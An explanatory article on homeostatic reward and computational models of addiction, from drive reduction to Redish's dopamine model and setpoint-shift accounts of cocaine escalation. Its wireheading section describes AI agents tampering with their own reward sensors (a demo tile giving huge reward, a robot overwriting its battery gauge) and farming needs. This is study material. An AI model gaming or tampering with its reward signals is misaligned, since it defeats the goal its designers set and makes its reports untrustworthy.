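# Addiction and the hijacking of internal sensors in agents with homeostatic reward

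## Homeostatic reward and the places where it can be deceived

Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps internal quantities such as temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow limits. An agent with homeostatic reward, whether an animal or a machine, learns from reward it gets for bringing such a quantity back towards its target level. Neuroscientists use the idea to explain why animals work for food and water and why they stop, and some engineers have used it for robots and software agents that have to look after themselves.

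Homeostatic reward can be deceived because it depends on the readings of the agent's internal sensors, and on what its brain or program computes from them, rather than directly on the water in the blood or the charge in the battery. A drug can hijack that computation, which is one way to understand addiction. An agent can also alter its own sensor readings without changing the state of its body or battery.

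### Needs, targets and internal sensors

A human body loses water all day through breath, sweat and urine. As this happens, the salts in the blood grow more concentrated, cells in and around the hypothalamus (a region at the base of the brain) respond, and the person becomes thirsty. Body water is a *regulated variable*, an internal quantity that must stay near some level, called its *setpoint*. The cells that respond to the salt are *interoceptive sensors*, meaning that they sense the body's own condition. A sensor's output is its *reading*, which may differ from the true value.

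A cleaning robot has the same structure in a simpler form. The regulated variable is its battery charge. The designer picks a setpoint, say 80 percent, and a circuit estimates the charge from voltage and current. The robot's program has no other access to the battery. If the circuit fails and reports 80 percent when the charge is 15, the program will not detect the low charge, and the robot will keep cleaning until the battery runs out.

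Bodies also depend on indirect evidence. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes how one part of the hypothalamus combines the levels of leptin, insulin and ghrelin, hormones that reflect the body's fat, carbohydrate and hunger respectively. These hormones are signals, not food or fat themselves, and a chemist can imitate them.

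### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn what to do by trial and error. At each moment the agent is in some *state*, picks an *action*, and receives a number, the *reward*, together with a new state. Its aim is the largest *return*, which is the sum of rewards over time with later rewards weighted down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of the same reward now. The *value* of a state, written V, is the return the agent can expect from there onwards. An agent does not know these values at the start, so it guesses and then corrects its guesses with the *reward prediction error*:

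δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Suppose a rat expects nothing from a lever, gets a drink worth 7, and nothing of value follows. The error, δ, is +7, and the rat's estimate of the lever goes up. After enough drinks the rat expects 7, the error is zero, and learning stops. If the lever then stops giving drinks, the error is −7 and the estimate goes down. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine neurons in the midbrain carry a signal much like δ, though Keramati and Gutkin write that these neurons "supposedly" do.

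In standard reinforcement learning, the model's designer decides in advance what earns reward, as *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) points out. This is fine for chess, but no designer sets rewards for a rat, so a theory of animal behaviour has to explain why water is rewarding.

### Drive and the reward for reducing it

Keramati and Gutkin's explanation goes through *drive*, an idea they take over from the psychologist Clark Hull, who made it the centre of a theory of motivation in 1943. Drive is a single number for how far the regulated variables are from their setpoints, and zero means that every need is met. Write hᵢ for the current level of variable i, hᵢ∗ for its setpoint, and H for the whole list of levels. Then

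D(H) = ( Σᵢ |hᵢ∗ − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

To compute it, take the gap between each variable and its setpoint, raise it to the power n, add up the results and take the m-th root. The parameters m and n set how steeply drive climbs as the gaps widen. When both equal 2, drive is the ordinary straight-line distance to the setpoint, as Yoshida and colleagues note. (The 2014 paper attaches that description to m = n = 1, which actually gives the plain sum of the gaps.)

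*Homeostatic reward* is the fall in drive that follows an outcome. If an outcome changes the internal levels by an amount K, then

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

An outcome that moves the levels further from their setpoints raises drive, so its reward is negative.

For example, n = 4 and m = 2 satisfy the condition n > m > 1 that Keramati and Gutkin need to match animal behaviour. With these values, drive is the square of the gap when only one need is away from its setpoint. In each row below, an animal receives one unit of water.

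| Short of water by | Short of food by | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 4.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The same drink is worth 3 to a mildly thirsty animal and 7 to a very thirsty one. Similarly, in experiments where each food pellet takes more and more lever presses to earn, hungrier rats keep pressing for longer. In the third row, an animal that is starving as well as thirsty gets less from the drink, because hunger still dominates its total drive. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with observations that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

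The last row matters most for what follows. An animal with no need for water gets a negative reward for drinking it. Several earlier models multiplied a fixed reward by the degree of deprivation, so a bigger drink was always better for a thirsty animal. Under drive reduction, a drink's reward rises with its size and then falls. For an animal 4 units short of water, a drink of 4 units gives a reward of 16 and a drink of 5 gives 15. Keramati and Gutkin proposed this inverted U as a testable prediction.

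They also proved that maximizing this reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable. As long as γ is below 1, the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that collects the most discounted reward also has the smallest discounted total of deviations from the setpoint. They explain why discounting is essential with the example of an hour's walk over a hill, where height stands for drive, each metre of descent is a reward and each metre of climb is a punishment. A walker who cares more about the near future goes down at once and stays at the bottom for as long as possible. For a walker who weighs all moments equally, climbs and descents cancel, so only the heights at the start and the finish count. Such a walker has no reason to avoid a detour over the summit, even if the summit is lethal.

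In simulation, the scheme kept agents from drifting far from their setpoint. One agent began 30 units away, without knowing which direction led back, and could move one unit up or down per trial. It stayed within 40 units of the setpoint for a million trials. Among 100,000 such agents followed for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units.

Those agents observed their internal state perfectly, and their setpoint never moved. Keramati and Gutkin list both as simplifications. They suggest that noisy observation of the internal state could bear on disorders such as anorexia nervosa, and that a setpoint that shifts with experience could help explain tolerance, drug addiction and obesity. Similarly, the proof holds only if the agent's estimate of an outcome's effect on the body is right on average.

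### Where the loop can fail

In a working agent these parts form a loop. An action changes the regulated variable, and a sensor measures the new level. The brain or program compares the reading with the setpoint, computes drive, and treats any fall in drive as reward. The learner uses the reward to compute a prediction error, updates its values and picks the next action. Interference can occur at any of these steps.

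A drug can push the regulated variable itself away from its setpoint, so that the next dose actually relieves a need the drug created. The sensors are accurate in this case, and the agent correctly learns that the drug brings relief.

Moving the setpoint changes what counts as a need. If the robot's target charge drops from 80 percent to 10, a nearly flat battery produces no drive. If the target rises, the robot develops a need even though its charge has not changed. Some researchers consider this kind of upward shift central to cocaine addiction.

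A false reading deceives the agent about its own condition, as with the faulty battery circuit. Animals can also be deceived in another way because they learn from food before digesting it. The brain estimates from taste and smell how much relief a food will bring, so it can mistake a calorie-free sweetener for nourishing food.

The computation of drive and reward can also be tampered with, at least in software. Anyone who can edit the robot's program can replace the formula with a large constant. The sensors will still measure accurately, but their readings will no longer affect the reward.

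The learner is the last place where the system can be deceived. If a drug or an electric current triggers the signal that normally represents a positive prediction error, the agent will come to value whatever it did just before, even though no need has changed and the brain has computed no fall in drive.

### Wireheading, tampering and farming

Researchers have stimulated the brain's reward system directly since the early 1950s, when James Olds, a psychologist with almost no experience of surgery, was learning to implant electrodes in rats from Peter Milner, a graduate student in Montreal. According to Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, Olds aimed his first electrode at the midbrain, but it ended up well forward of there. When he switched on the current while the rat was in a particular corner of the table, the rat kept going back to that corner. Milner built a box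 with a lever so that the rats could deliver the current themselves, and he and Olds published the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954).

Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, measured how often rats pressed a pedal that electrically stimulated their brains. Without current, a rat pressed about five times an hour or less once it was used to the box. With an electrode towards the back of the hypothalamus, rates of around 5,000 an hour were common, and one site in the midbrain produced 7,000. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. Well-fed rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet to reach the pedal, and they tolerated far more pain than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would tolerate for a meal.

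Olds saw that this counted against the drive theory of his day, which held that reward was only the reduction of a drive. The rats appeared to be working for stimulation that reduced no identifiable need. One explanation, in terms of the homeostatic loop, is that the current acts downstream of the point where the brain computes drive, so being full cannot weaken its effect and the animal has no reason to stop.

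Some of the data do not fit that explanation, however. Some rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down. One that pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session pressed only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours. At certain sites hunger also raised the rate of pressing, in one animal by 200 percent, though only at a single strength of current. At least some of the electrodes seem to have reached circuits that bodily need still influenced.

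The word "wirehead" comes from science fiction. In Larry Niven's stories, beginning with a 1969 novella, a wirehead is a person addicted to electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. In artificial intelligence, *wireheading* now means obtaining reward by acting on the reward channel, including its sensors, instead of achieving whatever the reward should track. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as the normal outcome for a sufficiently intelligent reinforcement learner, which is "incentivised to shortcut the reward sensor". A software demonstration, *AIXIjs* (2017), illustrates this incentive. An agent moves around a grid collecting ordinary rewards, and one tile lets it alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as roughly 10¹⁶, the largest whole number the program can safely handle. No other reward on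 the grid comes close, so an agent that maximises reward should head for that tile.

Definitions of wireheading differ. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short online post, limits the word to tampering with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm, gives drugs that mimic dopamine as an example, and puts sensor tampering in a separate category. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses a wider definition that covers any interference with how the agent's reward is computed or observed. The wider definition fits an agent with homeostatic reward more naturally, because its internal sensors help produce the reward.

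*Sensor tampering* is then a form of wireheading in which the agent's own act changes a sensor's reading but not the true variable. For example, a robot tampers with a sensor if it overwrites its battery gauge to read 80 percent when the battery is at 15 percent. The rat that pressed Olds's pedal was also wireheading but, as far as anyone knows, did not tamper with a sensor.

*Hijacking* is a broader term and does not require cleverness from the agent. It covers every case in which a drug, a substitute or the agent's own action produces the signal of a met need without meeting the need. A hungry rat drinking water sweetened with saccharin is an example of hijacking by a substitute.

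In *farming*, by contrast, the reward channel stays intact and every reading is correct. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave software agents a set of artificial needs, including a need to grasp things, and put them in a small world with a locked door and a key. Picking up the key relieves the need to grasp, so an agent can keep dropping the key and picking it up again, getting a little more relief each time the need has grown back. In other runs, Metoyer gave the agents an action that set all their needs to zero, which he counts as wireheading. A designer can stop farming by specifying the reward more carefully, but this doesn't help when the agent controls the inputs to the reward formula.

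The AIXIjs tile gives an enormous reward at every step forever. A homeostatic reward cannot do that, because it rewards falls in drive, and drive cannot fall below zero. A gauge that jumps to "full" and sticks there therefore produces reward only once, which caps the reward available from any deception. But needs grow back, and an agent that can reset them with one action may never learn the longer route to real food or a real charger. Animals become addicted even though their rewards depend on their needs. Many people have nonetheless assumed that the cap is enough protection because, as Metoyer describes the assumption, gaming a signal that can yield only a fixed amount should not be worthwhile. Does a reward that stops once a need is met protect an agent against deception, or does it only limit the reward from each deception?

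## Drugs that corrupt the learning signal

Satisfying a need can limit reward only if the need influences what the agent learns. In one well-known account of addiction, needs have no such influence. Cocaine increases dopamine in the brain directly, and nicotine and heroin do so indirectly. If dopamine carries the prediction error, every dose teaches the animal to value whatever it did just before, whether or not any need has changed.

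Redish (2004) built this idea into a computer model in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*. He cautioned that these drugs do more than raise dopamine, and that the dopamine effect is probably not the only reason people become addicted to them.

### An error that learning cannot cancel

Redish started from *temporal-difference learning*, the standard name for learning from prediction errors by comparing estimates at successive moments. After each step the agent computes the error δ and moves its estimate part of the way towards what actually happened:

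V ← V + ηδ

The *learning rate* η (eta) sets how far the estimate moves. If η is 0.5, each meal halves the error, which is the gap between a rat's estimate and what the food is worth. Recordings of dopamine neurons show a similar pattern. An unexpected reward sets off a burst, but after training, the cue that predicts the reward sets off the burst, and the reward no longer does.

For a drug, Redish replaced the ordinary error with

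δ = max( r + γV(next state) − V(current state) + D, D )

Here D is the dopamine surge that the drug causes chemically, and "max" means the larger of the two quantities. The first quantity is the ordinary error plus the surge. The second is the surge alone, and it acts as a floor: however high the rat's expectations climb, the error never falls below D. (Redish writes that the formula reduces to the ordinary one when D is zero. Strictly, it would still rule out negative errors, so it should apply only to states in which the animal receives the drug.)

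The table compares food worth 1 with a drug that has the same ordinary reward and a surge of 0.025. Redish used these values in his simulations of choice. The learning rate of 0.5 is only for illustration.

| Meal or dose | Food: error | Food: value afterwards | Drug: error | Drug: value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.025 | 0.513 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.513 | 0.769 |
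| 3 | 0.250 | 0.875 | 0.256 | 0.897 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.984 | 0.032 | 1.009 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.992 | 0.025 | 1.021 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.025 | 2.184 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.025 | 13.434 |

The two columns are almost identical for the first few doses. From the seventh dose onwards the floor applies, and each dose adds 0.0125 to the drug's value. By the 166th dose the rat values the drug more than a natural reward worth 3, although the drug's ordinary reward is still 1.

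This growth depends entirely on the floor. Without it, the error would be the ordinary error plus 0.025. The drug's value would then settle at 1.025 and learning would stop, so cocaine would act like a slightly more rewarding food.

Redish also uses the two parts of the drug's effect to explain how casual use turns into compulsion. The ordinary reward accounts for early use, and the effect of the surge slowly accumulates until it dominates. This explanation does not require the drug's effect on dopamine to change with use, though Redish notes that a modeller could add such changes.

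Redish called it "highly unlikely" that value really grows forever. To model the brain's compensation for repeated cocaine, he suggested shrinking the effect of all rewards by 1 percent with each dose. In the example above, the surges could then add at most 1.25 in total to the drug's value, however many doses followed. His simulations with this change gave similar behaviour, with finite values.

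### Price, cues and blocking

Redish's model implies that a user's choices depend on experience. In his simulations, an agent chose between the drug and an ordinary reward of varying size. Larger ordinary rewards drew the agent away from the drug, but less effectively after 750 to 1,000 actions than after 250 to 500. This fits the partial success of treatment programmes that give cocaine users vouchers as an alternative reward. Redish predicted that vouchers would work best early in the transition from casual use to addiction.

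Redish made a similar prediction about price. When he raised the cost of each choice, simulated agents cut back on both natural rewards and the drug, but the decline was about half as steep for the drug (a slope of −0.8 against −1.5). The model also predicts that drug use becomes less sensitive to price as drug experience accumulates, while the use of natural rewards stays equally sensitive. Experiments show that drug use responds less to price than the use of natural rewards does, which supports part of the prediction. A rival theory treats addicts as rational planners who discount the future, and Redish argued that it predicts the same sensitivity to price for drugs and natural rewards.

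The model also predicts two bursts of dopamine in an experienced animal, one at the cue and one at the drug. Phillips and colleagues had already found this in rats, using a technique that detects changes in dopamine within a fraction of a second. After the rats had learned to associate a sound and light with cocaine, both the cue and the cocaine raised dopamine sharply. *Cocaine Can Generate a Stronger Conditioned Reinforcer than Food* (Tunstall and Kearns, 2014) reports another result that fits the model. Rats pressed levers for cocaine infusions and for grain pellets, and although cocaine was the weaker reward, its cue could become the stronger motivator. Neither result shows that the error stays positive indefinitely.

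An effect called *blocking* allows a more direct test. Suppose an animal has learned well that a tone predicts food, and the experimenter then presents the tone and a light together before the food. The animal learns little or nothing about the light, because the tone already predicts the food and the prediction error is zero. On Redish's account, the error is never zero with cocaine, so the light should gain value however well the tone predicts the drug, and blocking should fail.

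Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler ran this test with rats in 2007. *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction* (Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues, 2009) describes the procedure. One group of rats first took cocaine with a tone, while a second group took it with no signal. Both groups then took cocaine with the tone and a light together. When the experimenters tested the light alone, it had become rewarding for the second group but not for the first, so the tone had blocked the light, as it would have with food.

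The result is strong evidence against an error that learning can never cancel, at least for cocaine. Nicotine may differ. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, took up Redish's proposal and reported that blocking was absent in subjects that responded strongly to nicotine. If that holds up, some drugs may produce such an error in some individuals, and this could be a reason why those individuals become dependent.

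### A rising reward threshold

Dezfouli and colleagues saw another problem with Redish's model besides blocking. In the model, a rat with a long history of cocaine use still learns about food normally, but human cocaine users respond less to money and sexual images than other people do. Earlier experiments had also found that the reward threshold, which is how strong an event must be before the brain's reward system responds to it, rose in rats with long access to cocaine but not in rats with short access.

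Their repair was to measure every reward against a *basal reward level*, ρ (rho):

δ = max( r + V(next state) − Q + D, D ) − ρ

Q, the value of the chosen action, takes the place of the value of the current state used earlier. The formula has no discount factor because subtracting ρ for each step of waiting has a similar effect, making delayed rewards worth less.

In a healthy animal, ρ is simply the running average of recent rewards. Drug use adds a second component, κ (kappa), that creeps upwards with every dose towards a maximum N and shrinks with every natural reward:

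κ ← (1 − λ)κ + λN after a dose, and κ ← (1 − λ)κ after a natural reward

The parameter λ is very small. If it were 0.001, for example, 1,000 doses would take κ about 63 percent of the way to its maximum.

The error still has a minimum, but that minimum now falls as ρ rises. When the surge is large (D = 4) and ρ is 1, each dose produces an error of at least 3, and the drug's value keeps climbing. When ρ reaches 4, the minimum error is zero and the value can stop growing. Above 4, the error can turn negative, which lowers the value. In a simulation of 2,000 doses, the drug's value stopped growing and, after long use, declined. A tone that had come to predict the drug then blocked learning about a light, as in Panlilio's rats.

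The same change reproduces the loss of interest in ordinary rewards, since κ also lowers the error after food. It also makes the simulated agent more impulsive, because a higher ρ increases the penalty for waiting. With more prior drug use, the agent increasingly chose a small reward now over a large one later.

Dezfouli and colleagues also simulated punishment. Their agent could either press a lever, which brought a shock and then a reward, or freeze, which brought a milder punishment and no reward. The shock always stopped the agent from pressing for a natural reward, but it stopped the agent from pressing for a drug only at first, not after long use. Vanderschuren and Everitt had found the same pattern in rats in 2004. A signal that the rats had learned to associate with shock suppressed cocaine seeking after limited use but not after prolonged use, and it suppressed sugar seeking in both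 cases.

This repair needs stronger assumptions than Redish's model, in which even a tiny surge eventually leads to compulsion. In the revised model, the drug's value can outweigh the punishment only if the drug's reward and surge are both large. This requirement may be an advantage, since only some rats keep seeking cocaine despite punishment, but the model does not explain which ones.

In both models, no punishment that follows the drug, however severe, could discourage even a beginner. If a first dose of the drug in the table leads straight to a shock worth −10, the ordinary error is about −9. The floor replaces it with +0.025, so the animal's estimate of the drug's value goes up. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledged that this prediction is questionable. They suggested replacing the maximum with a softer average, or assuming that the brain learns about such punishments through a pathway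 that does not use dopamine.

### Pursuing a drug one does not value

Long-term users often say that taking the drug is a mistake, and in controlled experiments they work hard for drugs they rate as low in value. A model with a single value for each action cannot represent this conflict, because the same value determines both the user's judgement and behaviour.

Keramati and Gutkin (2013), in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, give each action several values, one for each level of detail at which people represent it. The paper appeared a year before their work on homeostatic reward and doesn't model bodily needs. Brewing tea, for example, is a single step at an abstract level, boiling water and putting tea in the pot at a more detailed level, and a series of movements at the most detailed level. In the brain, abstract plans and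 motor habits involve different loops between the cortex and the striatum, a deep structure that receives much of its dopamine from the midbrain. Dopamine connections run in a spiral from the ventral (lower) striatum, at the abstract end, to the dorsolateral (upper, outer) striatum, at the habit end.

The spiral is useful because the abstract levels learn quickly, having fewer steps to learn about. Each level can therefore use the value from the level above as its target:

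δ(this level) = value at the level above − value at this level + D

The values at all levels eventually become equal for food, because D is zero. For a drug, the error at each level reaches zero only when that level's value is D higher than the value at the level above, so the surplus grows by D with each level down.

Keramati and Gutkin simulated a natural reward whose value settled at 10, then followed it with a punishment of 16. The table applies those two numbers to five levels. It assumes, for illustration, that D is 4 and that the top level values the drug at 10, the same as food.

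| Level | Food | Food, then punishment | Drug | Drug, then punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (abstract plan) | 10 | −6 | 10 | −6 |
| 2 | 10 | −6 | 14 | −2 |
| 3 | 10 | −6 | 18 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | −6 | 22 | 6 |
| 5 (movements) | 10 | −6 | 26 | 10 |

The person correctly judges at the top level that the drug does more harm than good, but the habit of taking it still has a strongly positive value at the bottom level.

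Keramati and Gutkin assume that the level with the most certain value estimates controls behavior. The abstract levels are in control early on because they learn fast, and the detailed levels take over with practice because their estimates eventually become more precise. Someone who suffers for an early dose will therefore stop, but after years of use the detailed, habitual levels are in control and the same suffering has little effect. On this view, relapse occurs when stress or a fresh dose weakens the abstract levels' control and exposes a dormant habit.

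This model also handles the two problems above. It sets no floor on the error, so each level's value settles at a finite number and the error at that level falls to zero. Blocking should then occur with cocaine, but only after extensive training. After moderate training, learning about the light would be blocked at the abstract levels but would continue at the habit levels. The same should be true of food, so experimenters can test the hierarchy without a drug.

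The best evidence for the hierarchy comes from dopamine recordings that Willuhn and colleagues made in rats over three weeks of cocaine use. A cocaine cue triggered dopamine release in the ventral striatum after very little training, but in the dorsolateral striatum only after extensive training. When the researchers damaged the ventral striatum on one side of the brain, the dorsolateral response did not develop on that side. The model reproduces all of these results.

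However, the training in that experiment was too short to make rats compulsive, so the link from dopamine to compulsion remains an assumption. Keramati and Gutkin proposed a sharper test. After long cocaine training, an experimenter would start following the drug with a strong punishment. The cue should soon push dopamine below normal in the ventral striatum, while dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum stays above normal. Each simulation result they plot comes from a single simulated animal. They also assume the division into levels without explaining how the brain discovers it.

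### A "drug" in the game of Snake

Computer scientists have also applied Redish's idea to artificial agents. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) proposed studying wireheading in software as a kind of psychological disorder, and tried out the approach on Snake, a game in which a snake moves around a grid eating seeds and grows by one cell with each seed. The game ends when the snake hits a wall or its own body, so every seed makes survival harder.

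The researchers added a second kind of seed, the "drug", which gave k times the ordinary seed's reward of 20 but made the snake grow by u cells. The learner was a *Q-learning* agent, which stores a value Q for every action in every state and corrects it using prediction errors.

Behzadan and colleagues called a policy addictive when it pursues short-term reward at the expense of the long-term total. They expressed this as a pair of inequalities: the state after eating the drug is worth less than the state after the alternative, but the drug's immediate reward more than makes up for it. They then asked how large k must be for the second inequality to hold however good the alternative is. On an n × n grid, a snake that starts with length L₀ can eat at most n² − L₀ ordinary seeds, which caps the value of the alternative. This leads to a sufficient condition:

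(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

A further condition, k < u, makes drug seeds worth less than ordinary seeds over a whole game. For example, with k = 6 and u = 8, a snake that filled the board by eating only drug seeds would score about 900 points, compared with 1,200 from ordinary seeds.

The experiments used an 8 × 8 grid, a starting length of 4 and γ = 0.9. In the baseline, the drug seed had no effect. A second setting had k = 1.5 and u = 4, and a third had k = 6 and u = 8. The researchers trained the agent 20 times in each setting, for up to 22,000 iterations.

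The baseline agents scored highest. The agents in the two drug settings levelled off at lower scores, with those at k = 6 ahead of those at k = 1.5. In tests, both drug groups ate slightly more drug seeds than ordinary ones, but the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues concluded that addictive wireheading is feasible in such agents, but acknowledged that better exploration might solve the problem.

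The experiment supports much less than that. According to the paper, the third setting meets both conditions, but with k = 6 the left side of the first condition is about 5.6 and the right side is 60. Meeting that condition would take a k above 55, and k < u would then require a single drug seed to add at least 56 cells to a snake on a board with 60 free cells, so the experiment did not test the theory. The lower scores also have a simpler explanation, since the snake grew several cells at a time in the drug settings but not in the baseline.

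The "drug" also differs greatly from Redish's. It is a larger ordinary reward, without a surge that learning cannot cancel, so the agent can learn its exact value. By the paper's definition, eating it brings the higher discounted return, which Q-learning maximises. The behaviour looks like a mistake only when someone adds up the score without discounting. Metoyer cites the experiment alongside later work on reward hacking and wireheading, but the snake never interferes with its reward channel. It is better described as an agent whose designers wrote a reward that conflicts with their own goal.

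### Why do animals pause between doses?

*Rethinking computational models of addiction* objects that models based on prediction errors may be "fundamentally misaligned with the lived phenomenon". A narrower problem for these models is that rats pressing a lever for cocaine wait between infusions instead of pressing as fast as they can, and keep their intake fairly steady over a session.

Redish lists this kind of regulation among the things his model leaves out. Dezfouli and colleagues explain that theirs cannot produce it either, because it has no variable for dose size and treats an animal's motivation as constant throughout a session, although each injection briefly satiates the animal. The hierarchical model adds more values for the drug but nothing that falls after a dose and recovers later. In all three models, a rat has as much reason to press the lever right after taking cocaine as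 it had just before.

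## Drugs that move the regulated variable and its setpoint

Another family of theories starts from the idea that each dose satisfies a need that later returns, which would explain the pauses between doses. These theories treat a drug as correcting an internal quantity, and addiction as a lasting change in that quantity or its target.

### Drug use as regulation

In their 1974 opponent-process theory, Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed that the brain responds to any strong feeling with a slower, opposite reaction that outlasts it. A person feels the difference between the two. Suppose a first dose of heroin produces a pleasure of 10 and an opposing reaction of 2. The user feels 8, then a mild low of −2 once the drug wears off. The opposing reaction grows with repetition. If it reaches 9, the same dose brings a pleasure of 1 and then a low of −9, so the user has a reason to take more,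 and sooner.

In 1999 Vladimir Tsibulsky and Andrew Norman explained the timing of doses with a *satiety threshold*, a level of cocaine in the body above which a rat stops pressing the lever. When the level falls back to the threshold, θ (theta), the rat takes another dose, K. If the body clears a constant fraction k of the drug per minute, the wait between doses is the time the level takes to fall from θ + K to θ:

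wait = ln(1 + K/θ) / k

Doubling a small dose nearly doubles the time a rat waits before taking the next one. Norman and Tsibulsky later added a lower "priming" threshold, below which rats do not seek cocaine. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* points out that rats wait longer after bigger doses, whereas standard learning models predict more responding for a bigger reward.

Serge Ahmed and George Koob proposed a model in 2005 to explain why cocaine intake rises over weeks. In the model, the regulated variable is the responsiveness of the brain's reward system, which starts below its setpoint. Cocaine raises it temporarily, but long use lowers its baseline, so the gap widens and the animal needs more cocaine to close it. This account is *allostatic*, meaning that the body copes with a lasting disturbance by operating at a new level instead of returning to the old one.

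The satiety and allostatic models do not include learning, so they cannot explain how a rat learns what the lever does, or why it stops pressing when the cocaine runs out and later starts again. *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) combines regulation with learning by using the homeostatic reward from the first section.

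### A fast variable and a slow setpoint

Keramati and colleagues assume that cocaine raises a regulated variable, h. An infusion lifts h quickly, and h then falls as the body clears the drug. Each dose also pushes the setpoint, h∗, up by a small amount that depends on the size of the dose. Abstinence slowly lowers the setpoint again. A simplified version of these dynamics, for illustration, is

h ← (1 − k)h, plus K after a dose

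h∗ ← h∗ − b, plus aK after a dose

Here K is the increase from one dose, k is the fraction that the body clears in each time step, and a and b are small constants. Keramati and colleagues keep the setpoint between 100 and 200 because no biological quantity can grow forever. Animals begin with a setpoint of 100, except where they study individual differences, and h is zero without cocaine. They use the same parameter values in every simulation.

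With the exponents from the drive table in the first section, which make drive the square of the gap, the reward for a dose is

r = (h∗ − h)² − (h∗ − h − K)² = K × (2(h∗ − h) − K)

The reward is positive only while h is more than half a dose below the setpoint. When h is closer than that, the dose would overshoot the setpoint by more than the current shortfall, so the reward is negative. By contrast, the dopamine surge in Redish's model, which learning cannot cancel, would reinforce the lever press at any level of intoxication.

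The simulated animal also plans ahead. It has learned what the lever does, predicts the result of each course of action, and chooses the one with the largest expected fall in drive. The table shows the effect of a higher setpoint when each dose raises h by 20. It assumes that a dose's effect halves every 15 minutes, but the first row ignores this decline during the first few doses.

| | Setpoint 100 | Setpoint 200 |
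|---|---|---|
| Doses needed to reach the setpoint from zero | 5 | 10 |
| Level below which another dose is rewarding | 90 | 190 |
| Doses per hour needed to stay near the setpoint | 14 | 28 |
| Reward for a dose taken at zero | 3,600 | 7,600 |

The first row corresponds to *loading*, in which rats start a session with a burst of infusions, as close together as the equipment allows, and then settle into a steady rhythm. Loading sometimes ends in a long pause because cocaine takes some seconds to have its full effect, and by then the animal has taken too much. In the simulations, the animal reached its setpoint with little overshoot when the lever stayed inactive for 20 seconds after each infusion. When the lever was inactive for only 4 seconds, the simulated animal took several extra doses and then paused for minutes. Keramati and colleagues predict the same difference in rats, although they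 note that older pharmacological models explain loading and pausing equally well.

### Escalation and the length of a session

In experiments that Ahmed and Koob published in 1998 and 1999, rats with access to cocaine for one hour a day took a low, stable amount, while rats with access for six hours a day took more and more over the following days. This rise is called *escalation*. Many laboratories have since observed it, though a minority of experiments did not reproduce it.

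In the model, escalation happens because the setpoint does not have time to recover between long sessions. A higher setpoint takes more cocaine to maintain because the body clears a constant fraction of the drug present per hour. An animal that maintains a level of 200 therefore has to replace twice as much per hour as one that maintains 100.

In Keramati and colleagues' simulation, the setpoint rose during a 3-hour session by as much as it fell over the other 21 hours. If both rates were constant, an hour of access would raise the setpoint seven times as much as an hour of abstinence would lower it. The next table shows what this implies for other sessions, counting the setpoint's fall in one hour of abstinence as 1.

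| Daily access | Rise during the session | Fall during the rest of the day | Net change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 | 23 | −16 |
| 3 hours | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 6 hours | 42 | 18 | +24 |
| 12 hours | 84 | 12 | +72 |

With one hour of access the setpoint stays at its lower bound. The full simulations gave the same pattern, with no escalation at one or three hours, escalation at six, and faster escalation at twelve. This matches an experiment by Wee, Specio and Koob, who found a minimum session length below which rats did not escalate. The threshold is some evidence for the model, since one might have expected escalation to increase gradually with session length.

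The model explains the size of the effect less well. Keramati and colleagues report that long-access rats ended up taking 200 percent more than short-access rats, or three times as much. Doubling the setpoint, the most the model allows, only doubles intake in the simple calculation above. Either the percentage is loosely worded or something else also raises intake.

The model also reproduces two findings about dose. When experimenters increase the dose per infusion, rats take fewer infusions and their total intake per hour hardly changes, as expected if they are replacing the drug their bodies clear. In the example, doubling the dose from 20 to 40 would halve the number of infusions and leave the total the same. Escalated rats take more than other rats at every dose, as expected if their setpoint is higher.

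Escalation can reverse. When Ahmed and Koob cut long-access rats back to one hour a day, the rats gradually took less, and further restriction to an hour a week sped up the decline. The simulated setpoint fell in the same way, but five weeks of limited access did not bring it all the way back. Keramati and colleagues also predict, though they had not tested it, that three hours a day would maintain high intake in a rat that had already escalated but would not cause escalation in a rat that had only had short sessions.

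### Shocks and priming doses

Ahmed (2012) paired cocaine with electric shocks for one session in rats that had a history of short or long access to the drug. Both groups sharply reduced their intake. When the shocks stopped, the long-access rats returned to their old rate within the first 45-minute session, but three sessions later the short-access rats were still taking less than before.

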